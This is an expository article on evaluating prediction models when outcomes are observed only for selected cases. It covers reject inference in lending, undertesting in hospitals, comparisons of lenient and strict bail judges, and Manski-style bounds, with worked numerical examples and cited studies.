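Prostate screening is a real example. Doctors usually order a biopsy only if a man's blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is above some threshold. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a 2003 study in which 705 of 6,691 men had biopsies. The study's corrected results for men under 60 implied that none of the approximately 2,300 men with a PSA below 0.9 had cancer. Finding one cancer in that group would have lowered the test's ranking score from 0.86 to 0.78. Using data from a trial in which men had biopsies whatever their PSA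 level, Cronin and Vickers estimate that the group contained well over 100 cancers.

Small but nonzero chances of being checked are also a problem, because they produce huge weights. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that this affects doubly robust estimators as well as simple weighting. They add that it is likely when doctors follow sharp rules, testing nearly everyone who has certain symptoms and almost nobody else.

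### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders face the same problem with refused applicants, and they call inferring the missing outcomes "reject inference". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main methods, which fall into three groups.

Reweighting counts each approved borrower as 1/p borrowers, where p is the chance that such an applicant is approved. In the first section's example, a bank approved 450 of 500 high-income applicants and 150 of 500 low-income ones, and weighting by income gives a default rate of 12% for all 1,000. This works only if some applicants of every kind get loans. If a lender refuses everyone with a score below 600, none of its borrowers resemble the refused applicants. Weighting then can't recover the refused applicants' default rate, even though approval depends only on the recorded score and the outcomes are therefore missing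 at random.

The lender could instead extend a trend. If default rates are 2% at a score of 700, 4% at 650 and 8% at 600, a logistic curve predicts about 15% at 550. The lender can use approved loans to check the curve above the cutoff, but not below it.

Other methods assign outcomes to the refused applicants and add these cases to the data. Hard cutoff augmentation labels a refused applicant as a defaulter if a model trained on approved loans predicts a risk above some threshold. In the example bank, that model would predict a 20% risk for each of the 350 refused low-income applicants. A 50% threshold would label them all as non-defaulters and give an overall default rate of 4.8%, while a 15% threshold would label them all as defaulters and give a rate of 39.8%.

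Parceling avoids this all-or-nothing result. It divides refused applicants into ranges by predicted risk and labels a share of each range as defaulters. The analyst chooses that share, which is often larger than the share of defaulters among approved borrowers with similar scores. For the example bank, doubling the assumed risk of refused low-income applicants raises the overall rate from 12% to 19%, and the repayment records can't show which rate is right.

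Selection models are designed to estimate that hidden difference from the data. James Heckman introduced the approach in 1979, and a later version, the bivariate probit, handles yes-or-no outcomes such as default. It has one equation for approval and one for default, each with an error term for everything not on file. If loan officers act on unrecorded signs of trouble, applicants who are more likely to be approved than their files suggest are also less likely to default, so the two error terms have a negative correlation. The model estimates this correlation and uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have defaulted.

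The bank approved 30% of low-income applicants, and 20% of those defaulted, but these figures are consistent with any correlation. A correlation of zero implies that 20% of refused applicants would have defaulted too, and one of about −0.34 implies 40%. The model's estimate comes from comparing different kinds of applicants and assuming that the error terms follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. If they don't, the estimate may be wrong. A better basis for the estimate is something that affects approval but not repayment, such as which loan officer happened to read the file.

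All three groups of methods therefore start from the same repayment records but make different assumptions about the applicants who have none. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when outcomes aren't missing at random, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgment, and that nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

New information about the refused applicants is more useful. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to check whether mortgage applicants had fallen behind on any other debt 24 months later. These data were available for nearly all the refused applicants, who defaulted on other products more often than approved applicants did. Other debts are an imperfect substitute, because someone who can manage a car loan may not be able to manage a mortgage.

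### Testing reject inference against known outcomes

Most studies of reject inference have tested it on approved borrowers, a practice Kozodoi and colleagues call inappropriate and misleading. A fair test requires repayment data on applicants whom a lender would normally refuse.

John Banasik and colleagues had such data in 2003, from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone but recorded whom it would normally have turned down. They could compare models trained on all applicants with models trained only on those the lender would normally have accepted. According to *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, a later paper from the same line of research, training on everyone improved predictions only modestly, and the bivariate probit achieved only a little of that improvement. In further experiments on the same sample, augmentation (here a form of reweighting) made predictions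 worse.

Kozodoi and colleagues used records from an online lender that had approved some loans at random. They also found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve a scoring model. One reason is that if outcomes are missing at random, a well-specified logistic regression trained on approved loans is already correct for each applicant. Methods that try to remove all the bias can also add more random error than the bias they remove.

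Correcting a model's evaluation was more valuable. A scoring model's average accuracy depends on the mix of applicants it scores, so testing it only on approved borrowers gives the wrong figure even if all its predictions are right. Kozodoi and colleagues give each refused applicant a prior chance of default, draw outcomes at random many times, and average the model's accuracy over the draws. When they used this estimate to decide what share of applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%. The method imputes the missing outcomes, so it depends on the prior chances being roughly right.

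They considered doubly robust estimation for this purpose but found it hard to apply. It requires predicting losses on refused loans, for which a lender has no outcomes, and it can't handle ranking scores, which are calculated from pairs of borrowers rather than one loan at a time.

### Unequal testing between groups

Many hospital data sets record untested patients as healthy, so no labels appear to be missing. If doctors test one of two equally ill groups less, a model trained on these records may predict less illness in that group. If doctors then follow the model, they will test that group even less.

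In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) worked out when such labels make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. They call any difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, and use undertesting only for a difference between patients at equal risk. Their simulations used two groups of equal size, with 10 medical features for each patient. Doctors tested nearly everyone above a certain risk and few people below it. A model trained on perfect labels could have separated the ill from the well.

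When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gap in ranking scores grew as testing became more unequal. The gap never exceeded 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group, because that group had fewer ill people to miss. A gap also appeared when the signs of illness differed between groups and doctors looked for the wrong signs in one of them. This may happen with heart disease, since its most telling symptoms can differ between women and men.

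These results concern only how a model ranks patients. A model can rank both groups equally well and still underestimate everyone's risk, and the undertested group will already have had more missed diagnoses.

The measured gap in testing between groups depends on which patients researchers compare. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) studied emergency visits at a hospital in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, but the White patients' median age was also nine years higher. When the researchers matched visits by the patient's age, sex, main complaint and nurse-assigned urgency rating, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

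| Test, matched visits | Boston: White minus Black | Ann Arbor: White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test and less likely to get the others. Matched patients may still have differed in ways that justified different tests. The data also can't show whether doctors tested one group too little or the other too much.

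Chang and Wiens propose a method for training models on such records. It first learns from tested patients, then replaces each untested patient's "healthy" label with an estimated chance of illness and repeatedly refits the model, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested. In one simulation, where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the method's median ranking score was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Discarding the untested patients gave a higher score (0.815) but a larger worst gap between groups (0.083 against 0.060).

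They also used hospital records of 5,301 patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% had received the relevant test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing policies. The method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses and higher than the model trained only on tested patients. It assumes that the recorded features include every common cause of testing and illness, and it provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

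### Weights with known probabilities

An evaluator sometimes knows the exact probability that each case will be checked, because a computer sets it. Corbin and colleagues studied software that predicts blood test results and advises doctors not to order a test if the result is nearly certain. Once doctors follow this advice, the only results that come back are those that were hard for the software to predict, so its measured accuracy falls.

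Suppose the software is right on 760 of 800 easy tests and 140 of 200 hard ones, or 90% overall. If it blocks all the easy tests, only the hard results come back, and its measured accuracy is 70%. If it instead withholds its advice for a random 5% of the easy tests, 40 easy results come back, and it is right on about 38 of them. Counting each of the 40 results 20 times brings the easy total back to about 760 correct out of 800, and the overall accuracy back to about 90%.

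Corbin and colleagues trained models for three blood tests on Stanford hospital records from 2015 to 2018 and tried them on 10,000 orders per test from 2020. They then deleted the results that the models' advice would have prevented. The measured ranking score fell by up to 20%, which they suggest could lead a hospital to abandon a tool that works. Withholding some advice at random and weighting the results recovered the true score, though the estimate was less precise when less advice was withheld.

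### Heart attacks and the limits of recorded features

Weighting is much less useful when doctors choose whom to test for reasons missing from the records. This happened at one American hospital, where 2,437 emergency visits led to catheterization and 65,854 went untested. The electrocardiogram models of Schubert and colleagues learned from some of the tested visits and did worse than chance on the untested ones. Weighting by the electrocardiogram wouldn't help.

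| Electrocardiogram | Patients | Ill | Tested | Tested and ill | Illness rate among tested | True illness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 | 135 | 90 | 67% | 10% |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 300 | 900 | 270 | 30% | 30% |

All 100 ill patients with normal traces have severe chest pain, and none of the 900 well patients with normal traces do. Doctors test 90 of the ill patients and 45 of the well ones. Among patients with abnormal traces, they test 90% of both the ill and the well. A model trained on the tested patients will therefore assign a higher risk to a normal trace than to an abnormal one.

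Weighting by the trace multiplies every tested patient in the top row by 1,000/135, or 7.4, whether ill or well, so the illness rate stays at 67%. If the records also showed who had chest pain, the 90 tested patients with it would count as 1.11 each and the 45 without it as 20 each. The weighted total would then be 100 ill and 900 well, which is the correct rate of 10%.

Schubert and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation in which 70% of illness left no sign on the trace. A model without weights had a ranking score of 0.378 among untested patients. Weights based on the trace didn't change that score, but weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on a symptom hidden from the model, raised it to 0.638. The reversal required both selective testing and illness that the trace couldn't show. When testing was fully selective, the reversal began once such illness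 made up about 35% to 40% of cases.

They also tried changing what the model predicts. In the simulation, a model trained to find only illness visible on the trace scored 0.638 without weights, though its estimates of total risk were less accurate than the correctly weighted model's. The hospital data fit this pattern. A model trained on Chinese patients to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked artery ranked the American hospital's untested patients well. Within 30 days, 2.7% of patients in the lowest tenth of scores had a major cardiac event, compared with 30.5% in the highest tenth. For a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the trace normal, the rates were 34.3% in the lowest tenth and 5.7% in the highest.

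## Using differences between lenient and strict decision makers

A bail judge sees the defendant in person and hears from the lawyers, and little of this reaches the file. Weighting released defendants by their recorded features may therefore fail to make them representative of detained ones, just as weighting by the electrocardiogram failed to correct the heart models. But some judges are more lenient than others, and if a court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges face the same mix of defendants, in both recorded and unrecorded respects. The lenient judges' releases then show how some of the people a strict judge would have detained behave once free.

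### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses those extra releases to compare an algorithm with stricter judges. It does not require guessing how any detained person would have behaved. It has four steps:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by the risk it predicts from their files.
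3. Remove the riskiest until the share of the judge's caseload still released equals a stricter judge's release rate.
4. Count the misconduct among those who remain, and compare it with the misconduct among the stricter judge's releases.

Misconduct usually means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 cases.

| | Detained | Released | Released defendants who commit misconduct |
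|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 300 | 700 | 84 |
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Lenient judge, after the algorithm detains 200 more | 300 | 700 | 55 |

The strict judge has fewer cases of misconduct among the people he releases than the lenient judge does, partly because he releases fewer people. Detaining 200 of the lenient judge's 900 releases at random would leave about 105 cases. The strict judge has 84, so he chooses better than chance, and the algorithm does better than he does, with 55.

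### What the comparison needs

Contraction fails if the lenient judge gets easier cases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) report in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that New York City assigns cases to judges almost at random. A rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts in five county courthouses, and most defendants appear soon after arrest, so police and lawyers can hardly predict who will hear a case. But judges can request particular shifts, so an analyst should compare only judges who worked the same kind of shift in the same courtroom and month. When Arnold and colleagues did this, defendants' recorded features did not significantly predict how lenient their judge was, though no such test can cover unrecorded features.

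Contraction also requires the most lenient judge to detain very few people. It leaves her 100 detentions in place, so it tests the algorithm on cases she has already screened. Working alone, the algorithm might have released 40 of those 100 because their files looked harmless, and detained 40 others, of whom 6 committed misconduct. If half of the 40 it released would have committed misconduct, its total number of misconduct cases rises from 55 to 69. If all of them would have, the total reaches 89, and the algorithm does worse than the strict judge. If the most lenient judge had detained only 20 people, the result would be much less uncertain.

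She also needs a large caseload. With 1,000 cases per judge, the algorithm's advantage of 29 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 51.

Contraction also assumes that the judges are about equally good at using information missing from the file. If the lenient judge is unusually good at this, her 100 detentions will include many dangerous defendants whose files look harmless, and the algorithm will get credit for her insight.

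*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls earlier uses of comparisons between lenient and strict decision makers largely heuristic and restates them in terms of an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable affects whether an outcome becomes visible but is otherwise unrelated to it, such as which loan officer reads an application. For bail, the instrument is the assigned judge. Judges must differ in how they treat defendants with the same recorded features, and assignment must be independent of the unrecorded ones. A judge must also affect misconduct only through the release decision. Arnold and colleagues consider this last assumption reasonable because bail judges make just one decision in a case, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

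Researchers can partly measure how much judges rely on unrecorded information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each judge to find which recorded features mattered to that judge's decisions. If a model predicts a judge's decisions almost perfectly, unrecorded information can't have influenced them much. If it predicts them badly, the judge may be responding to something relevant in the courtroom or may be inconsistent, and the model can't distinguish these cases.

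### The New York simulations

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City's bail judges. In one simulation, letting the algorithm decide reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These figures describe a larger change than contraction can test, because contraction only adds detentions. If the jailing rate stays the same, the algorithm must free one person whom a judge detained for every extra person it detains, and nobody observed how the freed person would have behaved. Suppose it detains 100 released defendants who have a 40% misconduct rate and frees 100 detained defendants whose files predict a 15% rate. This would appear to prevent 25 cases of misconduct. If the judges had detained those people for good reasons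 missing from the files, and their true rate was 30%, it would prevent only 10. Kleinberg and colleagues used the quasi-random assignment of cases, among other methods, to address this problem, and still concluded that the potential gains were large.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the New York decision as based on predicting whether the defendant will fail to appear. A judge might detain someone who would come to court but seems violent, and this would look like a mistake when compared with an algorithm that predicts only failure to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues address this objection by reporting that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in their simulations, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial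 disparities. This answers the objection for the aims they measured.

A later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan supports a narrower conclusion about the judges. He estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. Because this is a minimum, nearly all judges could be making such mistakes, or a large majority could be basing detentions on information or aims that the file doesn't show.

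The simulated gains also assume that the algorithm's decision is final, whereas real judges can ignore it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentences in response to risk scores but later relied on them less. It also cites Stevenson's study of HB 463, a pretrial reform that rural areas responded to more than other areas did. Outside rural areas, the release rate fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016.

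Albright (2024) found that recommendations can still have a large effect. In a natural experiment where bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, though some judges followed them more than others. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. The real gain from an algorithm therefore depends on which judges follow it and in which cases, which the New York simulations could not measure.

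### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction can't estimate what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. With random assignment, the misconduct rate among the defendants she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. New York has no such judge, so they estimate this rate by extending the trend in misconduct rates from stricter to more lenient real judges.

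In the invented court, the misconduct rate among released defendants is 12% for the strict judge (84 of 700) and 15% for the lenient one (135 of 900). Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 16.5%. By this estimate, 165 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released, including 30 of the 100 whom the lenient judge detained.

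The answer depends on the shape of the trend. If a third judge released 80% of defendants and 13.2% of them committed misconduct, a curve through all three points would reach 17.4%. Without any assumption about the trend, the lenient judge's records show only that the rate is between 13.5% and 23.5%. Arnold and colleagues tried several kinds of line and curve, and their main result held for all of them.

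They needed this rate to measure racial disparities among defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning what each would do if released. The next table shows the calculation for an invented judge with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. Extrapolation across judges has given misconduct rates of 20% for the white defendants and 30% for the Black defendants.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
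| Would commit no misconduct | 800 | 700 |
| Released, no misconduct | 680 (85%) | 560 (80%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 200 | 300 |
| Released, misconduct | 120 (60%) | 150 (50%) |
| All released | 800 (80%) | 710 (71%) |

Court records provide the numbers of released defendants, and the extrapolated rates provide the denominators. The overall gap in release rates between the two groups is 9 percentage points. It is 5 points among defendants who would commit no misconduct and 10 among those who would. Three-quarters of defendants would commit none, so the average gap between defendants with the same potential for misconduct is (0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 10), or 6.25 points. The other 2.75 points reflect the difference in risk between the two groups.

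An error in the extrapolation would carry over to this result. If the rate for Black defendants were 25% instead of 30%, the average gap would be 8.0 points.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap was 6.8 points after adjusting for the time and place of the hearing. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points (62%) remained between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The decisions of 87% of judges showed at least some disparity of this kind, and the disparity was larger among stricter judges.

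The usual way to study such a gap is to adjust for criminal history, the current charge and similar features. In New York this reduced the raw gap to 5.2 points, but the remainder is hard to interpret because the adjustment omits anything not in the file. It can also hide discrimination, since a longer criminal record may result from biased policing. Extrapolation avoids both problems, but it doesn't correct for bias in the measured outcome. If police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, released Black defendants are more likely to be rearrested for the same behavior, and the method will attribute part of the gap in release rates to risk.

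The same technique can correct an algorithm trained only on released defendants. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that a conventional algorithm scored Black defendants' risk 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than that of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They extrapolated the relationship between each recorded feature and misconduct to the whole population, then removed the part of each feature that differed by race among people with the same potential. This eliminated the disparity. It also reduced the average squared prediction error by 12.1%, because it adjusted for the missing outcomes. The corrected algorithm uses race explicitly, which may expose it to a different legal challenge.

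### When decision makers differ in skill

Many studies that compare decision makers assume that all of them rank cases in the same order and differ only in the threshold they apply. A lenient judge would then release everyone a strict judge releases, plus some others. This assumption, called monotonicity, fails if some judges are better than others at recognizing risk.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied radiologists who look for pneumonia. The study covered more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where two of the researchers work. If radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Instead, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, as Microeconomic Insights explains in *The role of diagnostic skill*.

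Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. One diagnoses pneumonia in 120 patients, 90 of them correctly. The other diagnoses it in 200, 80 of them correctly. An analyst who assumed they were equally skilled would conclude that the 80 extra diagnoses raised the number of missed cases from 10 to 20. The extra patients would then have a pneumonia rate of −10 in 80, which is impossible.

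Chan and colleagues' explanation is that radiologists regard missing pneumonia as worse than diagnosing it in a healthy patient. Radiologists who are less sure of what they see therefore diagnose more patients to be safe, but they still miss some who are sick. In the researchers' model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. SIEPR reports that they account for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Training radiologists would therefore help more than telling them all to use the same threshold.

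If bail judges behave similarly, the strict ones are often less skilled, and contraction favors the algorithm because it starts from the more skilled judge's detentions. The lenient judge's 100 detentions prevented an estimated 30 cases of misconduct, but detaining 100 people at random would have prevented only about 17. The other 13 cases could all have remained after the algorithm's additional detentions, raising the total from 55 to as many as 68.

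Extrapolation is less sensitive to skill, as a simple model from Arnold and colleagues helps to show. Let μ be the misconduct rate for all defendants, r a judge's release rate and λ a measure of skill, equal to the difference in true risk between the people the judge considers most and least dangerous. Then

misconduct rate among the judge's releases = μ − λ(1 − r)/2

With μ at 16.5% and λ at 30 percentage points, this formula gives the invented court's 12% and 15%. As r approaches 100%, the last term shrinks to zero, because skill makes no difference when a judge releases everyone. If skill varies but is unrelated to leniency, judges' rates scatter around a straight line that still ends at μ.

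Extrapolating the line gives the wrong misconduct rate if strict judges are less skilled. If λ is 20 points for the strict judge, his misconduct rate is 13.5%, and a line through the two judges reaches 15.75% instead of 16.5%. The error is small because the lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. It would be larger in a court where the most lenient judge released only 60%.

### Cases on which everyone agrees

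Comparing judges provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how well an algorithm can combine accuracy with fairness. It obtains exact answers only if outcomes are missing at random and the chance of release stays above some minimum for every kind of defendant. When judges see information that isn't in the file, it derives a range of possible answers.

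De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' unanimity as evidence of the outcome. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are known for every case. When the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they fill in the outcome the experts evidently expected. They can then weight the remaining cases by the inverse of their chance of having the outcome revealed. This weighting still requires outcomes to be missing at random among those cases.

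They tested the idea on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years of the call, and it was known only if a worker had chosen to investigate.

Filling in outcomes made little difference to measured accuracy on the real data. Workers rarely dismissed calls predictably enough for the 5% threshold to apply, and a model trained only on investigated calls already gave low risk scores to most of the calls they confidently dismissed. De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls, all of them harmless. A model trained only on investigated calls failed to recognize many of the harmless ones, which showed only when the test included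 the filled-in outcomes. Because the researchers had made these added dismissals correct, the experiment could not show how often real workers are right when they agree.

If the workers are wrong, the method reproduces their mistake. Suppose workers dismiss 980 of 1,000 calls about a certain kind of neglect, and 49 of the 980 children are in danger. The method labels all 980 as safe. A model trained on these labels learns to dismiss the same calls, and an evaluation that uses the labels counts all 49 misses as correct. The only evidence against these labels is in the 20 calls that someone investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognized that workers might share misconceptions and left this problem for future work. They also suggested a safer use of the method, as a warning. If a model trained on known outcomes gives high risk scores to calls that workers confidently dismiss, either the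 model or the workers must be wrong.

Researchers can also ask experts about outcomes that nobody will ever see. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to neurological patients whose doctors withdrew life support because they expected no recovery. Nobody can learn whether these patients would have recovered. The paper notes that weighting and imputation are hard to justify here, because the prognosis that the model should help with also determines which outcomes become visible.

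Experts who review a case afterward have more time than the treating doctors had and can record their uncertainty, but they may have learned the same rules of prognosis. If neurologists are too pessimistic about some kind of brain injury, the treating doctors will withdraw life support and the reviewers will agree with them. Evidence that both are wrong can come only from patients with that injury whom doctors kept alive.

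## Bounds when the unchecked cases may differ

Weighting, imputation and comparisons between judges each produce a single error rate by assuming something about the unchecked cases. An evaluator who doubts those assumptions can instead calculate bounds, the lowest and highest error rates consistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach in 1989. The evaluator can start with no assumptions about the missing outcomes and add them one at a time to see how much each one narrows the bounds.

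### Worst-case bounds

In the screening example, 200 of 1,000 people tested positive, and doctors checked 180 of them and found 144 ill; the other 800 tested negative, and doctors checked 80 of them and found four ill. Checks therefore found illness in 14.8% of the 1,000 people, and 74% had no check. If u is the unknown illness rate among the unchecked people, then

share of people who are ill = 14.8% + (74% × u)

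Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, between 14.8% and 88.8% of the 1,000 people are ill. The gap between these bounds is 74 percentage points, which equals the share of people who weren't checked. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives this as a general result for missing outcomes. Screening more people won't narrow the gap if doctors keep checking the same proportion.

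Sensitivity and specificity take one more step, because the missing outcomes affect both the top and the bottom of each fraction. Let a be the number of ill people among the 20 unchecked positives and b the number among the 720 unchecked negatives. Then

sensitivity = (144 + a) / (148 + a + b)

specificity = (796 − b) / (852 − a − b)

Both rates rise with a and fall with b, so the extremes occur when a and b take their own extreme values.

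| Ill among 20 unchecked positives | Ill among 720 unchecked negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 17% | 58% |
| 10 | 360 | 30% | 90% |
| 16 | 36 | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | 0 | 98% | 96% |

The third row is the Begg–Greenes estimate. Without its assumption, sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 98% and specificity anywhere from 58% to 96%, but not every combination is possible. For example, if sensitivity is 30%, specificity must be between 89% and 92%. *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* calls the set of possible pairs the "test ignorance region".

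Doctors checked nearly everyone who tested positive, so the false discovery rate must fall within a much narrower range, between 18% (36 of 200) and 28% (56 of 200).

### Limiting the difference

The lower bound on sensitivity is reached only if all 720 unchecked negatives are ill, although only 5% of the checked negatives were. An analyst can rule out such extremes by limiting how much the unchecked cases may differ from the checked ones. Statisticians call this limit a sensitivity parameter, but "sensitivity" here has a different meaning from the sensitivity of a test.

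In the next table, the illness rates of unchecked and checked negatives can differ by at most a set factor, in either direction. Unchecked positives are assumed to be ill as often as checked ones (80%).

| Largest ratio allowed | Illness rate among unchecked negatives | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.3% to 7.5% | 73% to 85% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 10% | 68% to 88% |
| 3 | 1.7% to 15% | 59% to 91% |
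| 5 | 1% to 25% | 47% to 93% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 18% to 98% |

Specificity stays at 94% or 95% for every ratio up to 5 because most of the unchecked negatives in each of these rows are healthy.

The calculation can also start from a conclusion and find the ratio that would overturn it. If a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 70%, the test meets that requirement unless unchecked negatives are more than 1.8 times as likely to be ill as checked negatives. The multiple of 1.77 in the study of death sentences is a similar threshold, at which a cruder calculation matched the 4.1% estimate.

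These ranges leave out sampling error. The 5% illness rate comes from four people in 80, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%. If the true rate among people like those checked were 12.3%, doubling it would put the lowest sensitivity at 47% instead of 68%.

### Defending a limit

Analysts need evidence for the limit they choose, or they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want. The direction of the difference is sometimes easier to defend than its size. If doctors check the patients who worry them most, unchecked patients should be ill no more often than checked patients with the same test result. This assumption alone puts sensitivity between 78% and 98%.

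Recorded features can indicate how much the illness rate might differ between checked and unchecked cases. Suppose that three of 40 checked negatives with a family history of the disease were ill, compared with one of 40 without, for an overall rate of 5%. If 180 of the 720 unchecked negatives have a family history, their estimated illness rate is (180 × 7.5% + 540 × 2.5%) / 720, or 3.75%. Taking family history into account changes the estimate by a factor of 1.33. If no other recorded feature matters as much, an unrecorded feature would have to matter considerably more than family history to change the estimate by a factor of 2.

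This comparison fails when doctors rely on something far more informative than anything in the file. In the invented heart clinic, where doctors acted on unrecorded chest pain, 67% of tested patients with normal electrocardiograms were ill, compared with about 1% of untested ones. No recorded feature would have suggested so large a ratio.

The reasons for missing outcomes can also narrow the bounds. Suppose the clinic was too full to check 500 of the 720 negatives, and the other 220 declined. The first group probably resembles the checked patients, so about 25 of them are ill. With no assumption about the 220, sensitivity is between 39% and 85%. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses this approach to estimate how common HIV was in Malawi. For women in 2004, assuming that results missing for just one reason were missing at random narrowed the bounds noticeably,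 and assuming this for three reasons narrowed them substantially.

### A general framework and a bank's loans

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, apply such limits separately to each kind of case. Among cases with recorded features x, let μ(x) be the rate of bad outcomes where the outcome is visible, π(x) the share of cases where it is hidden, and δ(x) the hidden cases' rate minus the visible cases' rate. Then

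true rate = μ(x) + π(x) × δ(x)

The analyst chooses the lowest and highest plausible δ for each kind of case. The method then finds the values of δ within these limits that maximize and minimize a measure of the algorithm's performance. Setting δ to zero everywhere assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and allowing every possible δ gives Manski's worst-case bounds.

Other data can supply the limits, including a substitute outcome that is visible for everyone, such as default on a different loan. Suppose this substitute agrees with the true outcome for 90% of approved borrowers, and 6% of refused applicants defaulted on another loan. If the agreement rate is also 90% for refused applicants, between 4% and 16% of them would have defaulted on the loan they were refused.

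Random assignment to judges is another source of bounds. In the invented bail court, the lenient judge's cases showed that 135 to 235 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released. Because assignment is random, the strict judge sees the same mix of defendants, and 84 of those he released committed misconduct. So between 51 and 151 of the 300 he detained, or 17% to 50%, would have committed misconduct if released. This range requires no assumption about the trend from strict to lenient judges.

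Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applicants had been refused or had turned the loan down. The researchers assumed that these applicants were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded features, but at most a fixed number of times as likely. If that number is 2, the default rate for all applicants could be as high as 3.3% (2% + 2/3 × 2%).

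The bank's choice of multiple would affect who gets credit. If it lent only to the least risky third of applicants, replacing a score trained on funded loans with one based on the highest risks allowed by a multiple of 2 would change the decision on 10.1% of applications. The multiple also affects estimates of how well the score trained on funded loans ranks applicants. Its ranking score was 0.637 if outcomes were missing at random, but could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 with a multiple of 1.5.

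The researchers also compared the score's errors for applicants with incomes below and above the median. If outcomes were missing at random, the typical error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group. (The paper calls these mean square errors, but with defaults this rare, figures of this size must be square roots.) The bounds for the two groups didn't overlap until the multiple reached 1.69. The difference could therefore disappear among all applicants only if some applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

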